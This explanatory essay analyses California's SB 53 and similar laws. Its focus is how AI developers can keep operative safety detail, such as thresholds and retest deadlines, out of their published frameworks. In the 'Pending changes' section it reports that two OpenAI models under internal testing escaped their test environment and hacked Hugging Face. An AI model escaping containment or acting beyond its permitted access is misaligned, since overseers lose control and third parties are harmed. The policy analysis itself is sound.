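# Thin Public Frameworks and Undisclosed Internal Safety Procedures at AI Developers

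## Published safety frameworks, internal procedures and the duties that attach to them

A company that trains the most capable AI models needs a rule for when to hold a new model back. Suppose, as an invented example, that its safety team tests whether people with no training in biology can get more than 40 percent of the way through a mock pathogen-making exercise with the model's help. If they can, the company will not release the model until its chief scientist approves extra safeguards, and the team will run the exercise again within six weeks. The company could publish the whole rule on its website. Or it could publish only that it tests models for biological risk and applies appropriate safeguards before release, and keep the threshold, the deadline and the chief scientist's role in a document that only staff can open. Staff might behave identically in both cases, but outsiders could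 check much less in the second.

Until recently, a developer making this choice mainly had to consider its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same requirements. If a developer has published the 40 percent figure, California's attorney general can now sue it for ignoring that figure. People disagree about whether the prospect of being sued leads developers to leave more of their rules unpublished, and whether the public loses anything if they do.

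### Two layers of rules

A *published framework* is a developer's public account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. California's statute uses the term "frontier AI framework". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses "safety and security protocol". These documents usually describe the harms that worry the developer, the tests it runs for them, the results it would find alarming, and how it would respond to those results.

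*Internal procedures* are the unpublished documents that tell staff what to do, such as test protocols, thresholds, sign-off rules and incident plans. *Operative detail* means the parts of a safety rule that decide a case, namely the number, the deadline, the required action and the person who decides. Without the 40 percent figure and the chief scientist, the rule above may still be true, but it no longer settles whether a particular model can be released.

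Every developer needs both a public framework and internal procedures, even without a law requiring them. Customers, governments and people who don't use the product want a readable document that doesn't change too often. The employee who runs the biology exercise needs the questions, the scoring sheet and the phone number of whoever can stop the launch. Much of that changes with the next model. Publishing some of it would be unwise because a later model could learn the test questions from the web, and a would-be poisoner could learn from them too. California's legislators evidently assumed both would exist, because they required frameworks to cover internal governance, the practices that ensure the framework's processes are followed. The dispute is over operative detail, which could go in either the framework or the internal procedures.

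### From voluntary policies to statutes

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. No law required either document. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to write and publish similar frameworks. Companies that fell short risked embarrassment but not a fine. CSIS counts 20 signatories and puts the commitments among the lightest-touch of the nine texts it compared, probably because governments negotiated them with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

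California's first attempt at a binding law went a good deal further. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have created new liability for harms that AI causes and required developers to build in a means of shutting their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report instead, which appeared in June 2025 and leaned heavily on transparency. Out of that came SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe it as a lighter and more flexible law whose requirements companies fill in as best practice develops. (Singer was a lead writer of the expert report, so this is a friendly account.)

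The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough. The bill therefore attached legal duties to a kind of document that developers were already publishing voluntarily. Researchers can study what the duties do by comparing frameworks from before and after the law.

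### What SB 53 requires

The Act's framework duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a few models had passed the computing threshold, including models from OpenAI and xAI, and expected the other major labs to pass it soon.

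The Act also covers only a narrow range of harms. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The scheme therefore does not cover a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice.

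A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
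4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need in order to run the model;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
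9. governing the company internally so that all of this happens;
10. managing the risk from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The list is long but contains no numbers. As Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, the Act does not specify which standards or methods a company must adopt; it obliges the company to follow whatever it has written. It is less clear how specific the framework has to be. A developer must publish one that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each matter, and it might satisfy the second item by stating a threshold or, arguably, by describing how it chooses thresholds. But the Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which sounds much more like internal procedures than a description of them, and the text does not reconcile the two phrases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi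 et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices that California faces at the start of implementation.

Two duties attach to the published text. The *adherence duty* requires a developer to comply with its own framework. The *truthfulness duty* prohibits materially false or misleading statements. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework.

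The Act makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If the company with the six-week retest announces that it met the deadline, and turns out to have been wrong for an understandable reason, it has a defence to the charge of misleading the public. The Act offers no matching defence for missing the deadline. On the face of the text, the duty of adherence is therefore stricter than the duty not to mislead, and its extent depends on what the company chose to write down.

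A developer may change its framework. It must review the document at least once a year, and when it makes a material modification it has 30 days to publish the new version together with a justification. The 30-day rule applies to modifications of the framework. If the six weeks appeared only in an internal procedure, the company could stretch them to twelve without telling anyone, so long as the published sentence stayed true. (Blacking out text in the published version is a separate matter, which the Act allows on listed grounds.)

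Besides its framework, a large developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations of the Act to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. That protection may prove important because these employees can compare the published framework with the internal procedures.

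Only the attorney general can bring a case. The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company at the bottom of the revenue range, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual sales, and for the best-known labs it is a far smaller fraction. The number of violations could matter more than the cap, but the Act does not explain how to count them. Ignoring a sign-off rule for a week might count as one violation or seven. A developer's lawyers probably worry as much about the lawsuit, and what it would make public, as about the fine.

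### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 gave it the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same language on frameworks, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its penalties are higher than SB 53's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may also issue regulations that add publication requirements, so New York might be able to require more operative detail without a new law.

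The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework duty starts only on 1 January 2028. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report that the act's computing and revenue thresholds match California's and that its penalties are on the same scale as New York's. Illinois adds a requirement for a yearly audit by an independent third party, also from 2028.

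Unlike the state laws, the EU Code of Practice is voluntary. Signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European rules are broader than the state laws. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and CSIS notes that the European regime also covers societal harms such as large-scale manipulation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches of the Act. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far above the American caps.

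### Pending changes

SB 53 may soon change. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the state, the episode fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the Act's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or realised catastrophic harm. By August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

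Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed officials to recommend amendments and consider measures including independent verification of the frameworks. The Governor of California published the recommendations on 18 November in the release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The most consequential recommendation for published frameworks is that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards. Under SB 53, developers write the rules they must follow, and a state baseline would take away some of that control.

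These proposals have not changed SB 53's text. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported at the start of December that Newsom was planning a further order to let agencies fast-track new AI rules before the legislature had passed them. In 2026 California did enact AB 1405 and SB 813, which lay the groundwork for outside checks by setting up a state-recognised system of AI auditors and verification organisations (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

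The federal government could override these state requirements. According to CSIS, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws it considers onerous. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, so the larger threat is Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would override state AI laws and give Washington power to block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December 2026. If either does, SB 53 by its own terms will not apply to the extent that the new law preempts it.

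For now, the company with the 40 percent rule still chooses the wording of its public framework and must then follow it. Some critics argue that the adherence and truthfulness duties lead companies to keep operative detail private, because they could be sued over each precise public promise. Others think such detail belongs inside the company anyway, where staff can revise it quickly and attackers cannot study it. An intermediate position is that the public may get a summary as long as regulators and auditors see everything.

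## Four ways operative detail can stay out of the published document

Suppose another company has a simpler rule. Its safety team tests each new model against 50 practice computer networks. If the model breaks into 30 or more, the company holds it back from release, adds safeguards and tests it again within 14 days. The deadline matters because staff keep using the model internally during the hold, so a slow retest means they work for weeks with safeguards that nobody has checked.

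Suppose a model breaks into 33 networks. The company holds it back and adds safeguards, but the team is busy and retests it only on day 30, past the company's 14-day deadline. The model passes, and the company releases it the next day. Whether the company has broken California law depends largely on whether it wrote the deadline in its published framework or only in an internal document.

A developer whose internal rule sets a deadline can publish the whole rule, or it can keep the deadline out of the published document in four ways: black it out in the published text (redaction), never put it there (omission), point to an internal plan that contains it (reference), or publish a shortened version of a fuller document (summary). Of these four, SB 53 has express rules for frameworks only about redaction. The EU code expressly provides for summaries.

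### Redaction

Subdivision (f) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to comply with the section. The redactions must be "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with a federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

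The invented company could therefore black out the number 14 in its published rule and note that the redaction covers a deadline, withheld to protect public safety. Readers would learn that a deadline exists and the company's stated reason for hiding it. A journalist could ask how knowing when a retest is due would endanger anyone. But the duty to describe a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company could argue that even a description would help an attacker, and publish the redaction with very little explanation.

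The Act does not define "necessary". On an ordinary reading, a company that can protect a secret by redacting one number is not allowed to redact the paragraph around it. An earlier New York bill, *A. 6453*, used the softer phrase "appropriate redactions". Martinez (2025), in the *American University Business Law Review*, finds it unclear which justifications will suffice in California and how much redaction they will support.

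Martinez also points out that the clause protects the developer's own trade secrets, but the developer's safety work may contain somebody else's, such as a test licensed from an outside firm under a non-disclosure agreement. The developer would then have to argue that some other law makes the redaction necessary. The outside firm can sue it for breach of contract if it redacts too little, and the state may penalize it if it redacts too much. Martinez advises rewriting the agreements to expressly allow the disclosures SB 53 requires or permits. A developer drafting a framework can avoid the problem more easily by leaving the licensed material out of the document.

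The developer initially decides what to redact without needing anyone's approval, and it does not have to file an unredacted framework with the state. If it redacts too much, it has arguably failed to publish "a compliant document", which is a violation, but only the attorney general can sue over it. Rivals, researchers and ordinary readers can only complain to the attorney general. Employees with whistleblower protection can also report a violation. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 contains no such clause, so an attorney general who doubted a redaction would have to rely on more general powers of investigation, or sue and seek the text in court.

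New York's RAISE Act will allow redactions on the same grounds and with the same duties. The Act also expressly rules out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

It is unclear whether any large developer has redacted part of its framework. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) gave the protection of trade secrets as an example of the tricky questions companies faced that November, before SB 53 took effect. No public tally of redactions seems to exist, but anyone can check a particular framework, since a lawful redaction should normally leave a visible gap with an explanation. Finding no redactions is not very reassuring, because it is equally consistent with a framework that contains everything and with one that never contained anything worth redacting.

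### Whether a threshold or a sign-off rule can be a trade secret

Trade secrecy is probably the permitted ground that a company's lawyers would think of first. It is narrower than it sounds, because information must pass two tests under California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act. It must have actual or potential economic value because the public, or other people who could profit from it, do not generally know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The New York Legislature's *S. 6953--A*, an earlier version of the RAISE Act, contains a very similar definition, and its list of things that can qualify includes plans, methods, processes and procedures. Internal safety procedures could therefore be trade secrets if they pass both tests.

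The company can easily show reasonable efforts to keep the document secret, because it restricts access and makes staff sign confidentiality agreements. Economic value is harder to show, and the case for it differs for each part of the invented rule.

A rival who learned that the threshold was 30 networks out of 50 would know something about how cautious the company is, and might make a better guess at whether its next model will be late. That has some commercial value, but it would not help the rival build a better model. Industry practice also weakens the claim. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that July, called thresholds "ubiquitous" in the field and quoted published examples from Google and OpenAI. Google had defined a critical level of hacking ability partly by whether a model could cut the cost of high-impact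 attacks by a factor of ten or more. A company could reply that these thresholds are defined in words, and that a score on a private test reveals more, but that reply would not apply to a score it had already published.

The company has a much stronger reason to withhold the test behind the score. It spent money building the 50 practice networks, a competitor could save that money by copying them, and publishing them would spoil the test. According to Martinez, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers keep proprietary evaluation datasets private. A company could fully accept that argument and still publish the number 30.

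The 14-day deadline is a weak candidate, and so is a rule that the head of security must approve the release. A competitor could hardly make money from either. Secrecy might spare the company embarrassment if, for example, the head of sales approved releases, but that is not the kind of economic value the test means. The company could instead cite public safety as the ground for redaction. That would be a plausible reason to hide the number of suspicious requests that gets a customer banned, because an attacker could stay just below it, but it is much less plausible for a retest deadline.

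This analysis applies a general test to a new subject, and no court appears to have ruled on an AI safety threshold. If the reasoning is right, the redaction clause covers test materials well but deadlines and approvers poorly. An outsider would need to know the deadlines and approvers to tell whether the company kept its word.

### Omission

The company could instead publish "We test models for hacking ability before release, and we add safeguards and retest where the results call for it" and mention the 14 days only in an internal procedure. The Act would not then require it to describe or justify the omission, or to keep the internal text for five years. Those duties arise when a developer "redacts information in a document", and the published document contains nothing to redact.

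The same gap could matter to the outside auditors whom Illinois will require from 2028. A developer must give them unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But the sentence above omits the deadline rather than redacting it, so an unredacted copy would not include it either. To find the deadline, an auditor would have to use the broader right to any material reasonably necessary for the audit.

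Industry groups distinguished between redaction and omission while the bill was still before the legislature. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote that September, reproduces a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that making developers justify redactions was "less effective" than not requiring them to disclose confidential information at all. The redaction clause stayed in the bill. But the groups also thanked the bill's author for amendments that had changed the level of detail required in the framework, and a developer has less to redact if it can include less detail.

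Omission has limits. The framework must still describe the developer's approach to all ten matters on the statutory list, so a document that skipped thresholds or incident response altogether would not comply. The truthfulness duty also covers misleading statements as well as false ones, and a statement can mislead by omission. If a developer published a statement that it retests "promptly" while its internal procedure allowed six months, the attorney general would have a decent argument that the statement was misleading.

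*Relocation* is moving published operative detail out of public view. A company would be doing this if it deleted the 14 days from its published framework but kept them in an internal procedure. Relocation changes the framework, so if the change is material, the 30-day notice rule applies and readers get one chance to notice it. A company never has to give readers that chance if its first framework under SB 53 was already thin.

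### Two readings of "framework"

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and requires the developer to publish a document that describes how it "approaches" the ten matters. Whether a company may lawfully omit something as central as its threshold depends on which of these two phrases prevails.

Under what might be called the protocols reading, the framework consists of the protocols themselves, so the developer must post them and can withhold text only through the redaction clause. The definition supports this reading. So does the requirement that a developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, since it is easier to see how a company implements a protocol than how it implements a description of one. The redaction clause also supports it, because a developer that could leave out anything sensitive would rarely need to redact.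 In the California Legislature's September analysis, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, described developers as publishing their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", which implies that a fuller text exists. The Act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

The description reading lets the developer publish an account of its approach and keep the protocols inside. Its best support comes from the bill's history. In July 2025, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded, the bill would have required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" that described a similar list of matters "in specific detail". The list included:

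- the testing procedures that the developer used to assess catastrophic risk;
- how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments;
- whom it would notify after a critical safety incident, and on what timeline;
- the schedule, "specified in days", on which it would report assessments of risk from internal use.

The amendments of 5 September removed the phrase "in specific detail" and most of these particulars, and added the word "approaches". *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group, cites the removal of testing disclosure requirements as an example of how the final bill was pared down. A court would probably hesitate to read into the definition a duty that the legislature had just removed from the operative text. The definition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its wording was carried over from the July version's definition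 of a safety and security protocol rather than chosen to fit the new, looser sentence.

By comparison, New York's draft A. 6453 would have made developers publish "a copy of the safety and security protocol", and the New York Legislature at one stage defined such protocols as ones that "specify" protections and procedures. Legislatures use such language when they want the working document. The final RAISE Act replaced it with California's language. Supporters of the description reading can answer that the redaction clause also applies to the transparency reports that accompany new models, so it serves a purpose under either reading.

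A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), covered the final text in September and partly supports each side. The committee expected only a "summary" of cybersecurity safeguards and a "description" of how the developer would respond to incidents, but it expected a fuller explanation of thresholds, "including the capability thresholds the developer will use". It had explained in its July analysis that outside experts can test a model against a published threshold to check whether the developer's own report is accurate.

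The description reading is probably the stronger one for most of the ten matters, because the amendments point to it so directly. Thresholds are the likeliest exception. The invented company would be on weak ground if it left out the 30 networks, and on much safer ground if it left out the 14 days. (Committee analyses are evidence of what legislators intended and do not bind a court.)

No court or regulator appears to have chosen between the readings. SB 53 gives them few chances to do so, because only the attorney general can sue and no state agency has a general power to write rules under the Act. New York's financial regulator, by contrast, will have that power, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's RAISE Act defines a framework in the same words as SB 53, according to IRMI's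 *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so the first official answer may well come from New York. Until then, lawyers will rely on their own interpretations. Davis Polk, for example, describes both laws as requiring frameworks to cover their subjects "in detail", a phrase that does not appear in California's list of duties.

### Reference to an unpublished plan

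The company could also write, "When a model shows advanced hacking ability, we follow our Cyber Release Plan." The plan, which includes the 30 networks and the 14 days, is stored on an internal server. OpenAI's framework refers to an incident response plan in roughly this way. Readers learn that a plan exists and what it is about. It is harder to say whether the company owes it to the public to follow the plan, and SB 53 has no provision on this.

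Whether the late retest breaches the framework depends largely on the framework's verb. If the framework states only that the company "maintains" a plan, the company complies by having one, and the late retest is an internal matter. If it states that the company "follows" the plan, the company has made a public promise about its conduct. The plan required a retest by day 14, and the team did not run it until day 30, so the company did not follow the plan. On this argument, the company has breached its framework even if the plan is not part of it, because the promise to follow the plan was published.

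The attorney general could go further and argue that the plan is part of the framework, using the contract law doctrine of incorporation by reference. California courts will generally treat an outside document as part of a contract if the contract refers to it clearly and the other side knows its terms or can easily get them. The company's lawyers would reply that the doctrine does not fit, because a framework is not a contract and the public cannot get the plan. But the availability condition exists to protect people from terms they have never seen, and this company wrote the terms. It would be odd to let the company escape its own plan because it had hidden the plan from everyone else.

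Incorporating the plan into the framework would create a second problem for the company, because it would have had to publish the plan and to describe and justify any redactions. The attorney general could therefore argue that the company unlawfully failed to publish part of its framework or, in the alternative, that the plan is separate and the company broke its published promise to follow it. A company that wants to avoid both claims will prefer to say that it "maintains" the plan rather than that it "follows" it.

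Even a firm promise to follow a plan can mean little if the company may rewrite the plan at will. On day 13 it could change a 14-day deadline to 60 days, and on day 30 it would still be on time. The published sentence would not have changed, so the company would probably not have to notify the public. It could fix this by naming a specific version in the framework, such as "version 3 of our Cyber Release Plan, dated 1 March". It would then have to publicly edit the framework before relying on version 4. Naming a version would also make it harder to dispute which deadline applied on the day of the breach.

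### Publishing a summary

Signatories to the European code on general-purpose AI (GPAI) are expressly allowed to show the public less than they show the regulator. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a signatory to give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it. Measure 10.2 requires the signatory to publish only "a summarised version", and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A signatory need not publish even this if all its models qualify under the code as similarly safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

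Signatories may also cut more than California allows. They may remove text to keep their safeguards effective and to protect "sensitive commercial information". That phrase could easily cover a threshold or release schedule that would fail the trade-secret test. Measure 10.2 does not require signatories to mark the cuts or explain them to readers.

The full document may not be a complete manual either. Measure 1.1 calls for a "high-level description" of the signatory's processes and measures. But the framework must describe and justify both the points in a model's development that trigger lighter tests and the criteria the signatory uses to decide that a risk is acceptable. Any risk tiers in those criteria must be measurable. The framework must also set out who is responsible for what. The invented company's score of 30 would probably have to appear in its European framework in some form,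 but the 14 days might not. A detailed account of the company's evaluations would go into separate records, which the AI Office can request.

Measure 1.2 commits signatories to implementing the processes and measures in the full framework, whatever the summary contains. Their periodic assessments, due at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, must record any failure to adhere to the framework and the reasons for it. If the 14-day deadline is in the full text, the company must record the late retest as a lapse, whether or not the public ever saw the number. The company must also send the AI Office each updated version with a changelog explaining what changed and why.

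California has no equivalent arrangement. A company that posted its European summary to satisfy SB 53 would rely on the description reading, under which the summary would count as its framework and only its contents would bind. The company could then be accountable for the deadline in the EU but not in California, because the summary doesn't mention it.

### The late retest under each arrangement

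The table shows how the invented company's late retest plays out under each arrangement. It assumes the description reading of SB 53. It also assumes that the company announced at launch that it had "complied with its framework", because missing a deadline does not break the truthfulness duty unless someone also makes a false or misleading statement.

| Where the 14-day deadline is | Does the late retest break the adherence duty? | Does the announcement break the truthfulness duty? | Must the company announce a change from 14 days to 60? |
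|---|---|---|---|
| Published in full | Yes | Yes, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Yes, within 30 days and with reasons, if the change is material |
| Redacted | Yes, because the covered text is still in the framework | Same as for full publication, though outsiders cannot tell | Yes, if material, though it may cover the new number too |
| Omitted | No | No | No |
| In an internal plan that the framework refers to | Probably, if the framework promises to follow the plan; no, if it only mentions the plan | Probably, if the framework promises to follow the plan | Probably not, unless the plan counts as part of the framework |
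| In a full text behind a published summary, under SB 53 | No, if the summary leaves it out | No | No, unless the summary changes |
| In a full text behind a published summary, under the EU code | The code's own commitment to implement the framework applies | SB 53's duty does not apply to the European framework as such | Yes to the AI Office; to the public only so far as necessary |

In the omission row, the company still may not lie about its retesting. If it told reporters that it always retests within two weeks, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the truthfulness duty covers wherever the deadline is written. But the company can avoid the subject. That is harder with full publication, because a large developer's transparency report for each new model must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil the framework's requirements. The launch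 team would have to decide what to write about a retest that ran 16 days late. If the framework contains no deadline, the company does not have to account for one in the report.

The protocols reading would change the omission row completely, because the internal procedure would then be part of the framework. The late retest would break the adherence duty, the launch announcement would be false, and a material change to the deadline would require notice. The company would also have committed a separate violation when it posted the framework without the procedure and didn't treat the omission as a redaction.

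## The argument that binding duties push detail out of public view

The company that retested late is in legal trouble mainly if it published its 14-day deadline. At the framework's yearly review, its lawyers could recommend hiring more testers to avoid missing the deadline again. They could also recommend deleting the number 14, which would require at most a published justification. Some critics of laws like SB 53 expect companies to delete such details.

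### The critics

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, comes closest to making the full argument. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with it. If the most safety-conscious company treats binding legislation as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", Gallagher expects the rest of the industry to do the same. Gallagher argues that rules companies write for themselves "will converge on the weakest rules".

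Other critics focus on how little the law requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk. The group added that a developer can discard any commitment by publishing an updated policy. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* describes the law as a foundation for "disclosure of intentions", because companies must describe what they do but need not prove that it works.

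These critics show that SB 53 permits thin frameworks, but the law could permit them without affecting what companies write. The relocation argument also depends on the claim that the law gives companies a reason to write less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* made that claim about the truthfulness duty, arguing that companies have an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk if any statement might turn out to be "materially false or misleading".

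### From the framework to the internal procedure

If a company's published framework sets a retest deadline and staff miss it, the attorney general can sue over the delay and may also be able to sue over any later announcement that the company followed its framework. Missing an internal deadline that the framework never mentions creates neither risk.

Lawyers therefore have good reason to read the public text closely. The law firm ZwillGen warned in October 2025 that misleading statements or disclosures might now result in civil liability, and that legal teams would have to assess portions of their companies' internal protocols. A lawyer doing this will ask what happens if the company doesn't keep a commitment in the text. The safety team has little reason to argue for keeping the number 14 in the public text, because it can still follow the internal procedure, which includes the number.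 The deletion hurts readers outside the company, who take no part in the decision.

Moving the deadline also narrows what an employee can report. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only violations of the Act and activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee can report a missed published deadline as a violation, but if the deadline was internal, the employee generally has to show the danger, which is much harder if the model later passes its retest.

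A company can act this way in good faith. It may sincerely intend to retest within 14 days, and may even set staff a target of seven, since missing an ambitious internal target does not breach the framework. On this argument, a cautious lawyer at a well-run company would still prefer to keep both numbers unpublished.

In the LessWrong discussion, a participant called tlevin replied that companies can't stop publishing altogether, because the law also requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. But what they publish could still be vague unless SB 53 requires detail, which tlevin thought it "probably" did, depending on how the state implements it. On the description reading of the Act, a company can publish everything the law requires and still leave out the 14 days.

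### Why a small fine could be enough

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for the worst events, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Gallagher argues that the final cap of $1 million does little to deter companies and compares it with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion.

The relocation argument can hold even if the fine is too small to make a company keep its promises, because deleting a promise costs much less than keeping it. Delaying a major release by two weeks to finish a retest might cost a company tens of millions of dollars in sales, so it might rather risk the fine. Having a lawyer delete the retest deadline costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of a small fine could justify it.

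A developer that committed a breach would also face consequences beyond the fine. The attorney general would probably ask for internal documents and emails, and reporters would have a simple story about a safety-focused company breaking its own safety rule. Before the legislature voted on SB 53, OpenAI warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", according to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act, is a 1970 law that began as a seemingly simple duty to check projects for environmental harm and led to long legal battles.

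The comparison is imperfect, because private groups can sue under CEQA but only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) also point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 does not focus on making companies liable for harm their systems cause. But a broken public promise could still help someone suing under another law. A customer might quote it in a false-advertising claim, or an injured person might offer it as evidence of carelessness. Moving the detail into internal rules would make such a case harder to start, because the plaintiff would have no broken promise to quote in the complaint. Some risk would remain, since a plaintiff can often obtain internal rules once a case is under way.

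### What outsiders would lose

If the company publishes its whole rule, an outsider who hears that a model broke into 33 of the 50 networks can predict that the company will hold it back and retest it within two weeks. Customers can plan around the delay, and someone who thinks 30 is too lenient a threshold can object before any model reaches it.

Publication can also change what happens inside the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of that policy at Anthropic, says he believes most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had leadership's support. Anthropic had also published a report on its safeguards against misuse. When staff considered changing those safeguards or granting exemptions, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. An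 internal procedure would not create that particular pressure.

Outsiders also use published text to compare companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies on topics such as capability thresholds. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that preceded SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that such comparisons can improve companies' behaviour. They hope for a "race to the top", because a company that falls short will stand out if companies disclose their safety measures and third parties verify them. Retest deadlines and sign-off rules are much easier to compare than scores on different companies' private tests, so it is unfortunate that SB 53 makes them relatively easy to leave out.

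The third loss is notice that a company has weakened a rule. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of published frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified what had changed. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. Where companies had published an account, it failed to fully identify 70 percent of these changes, against 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. (An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu adjudicated, with no second human coder. The line between full and partial identification proved hard to draw consistently, though the pattern survived a change of model.)

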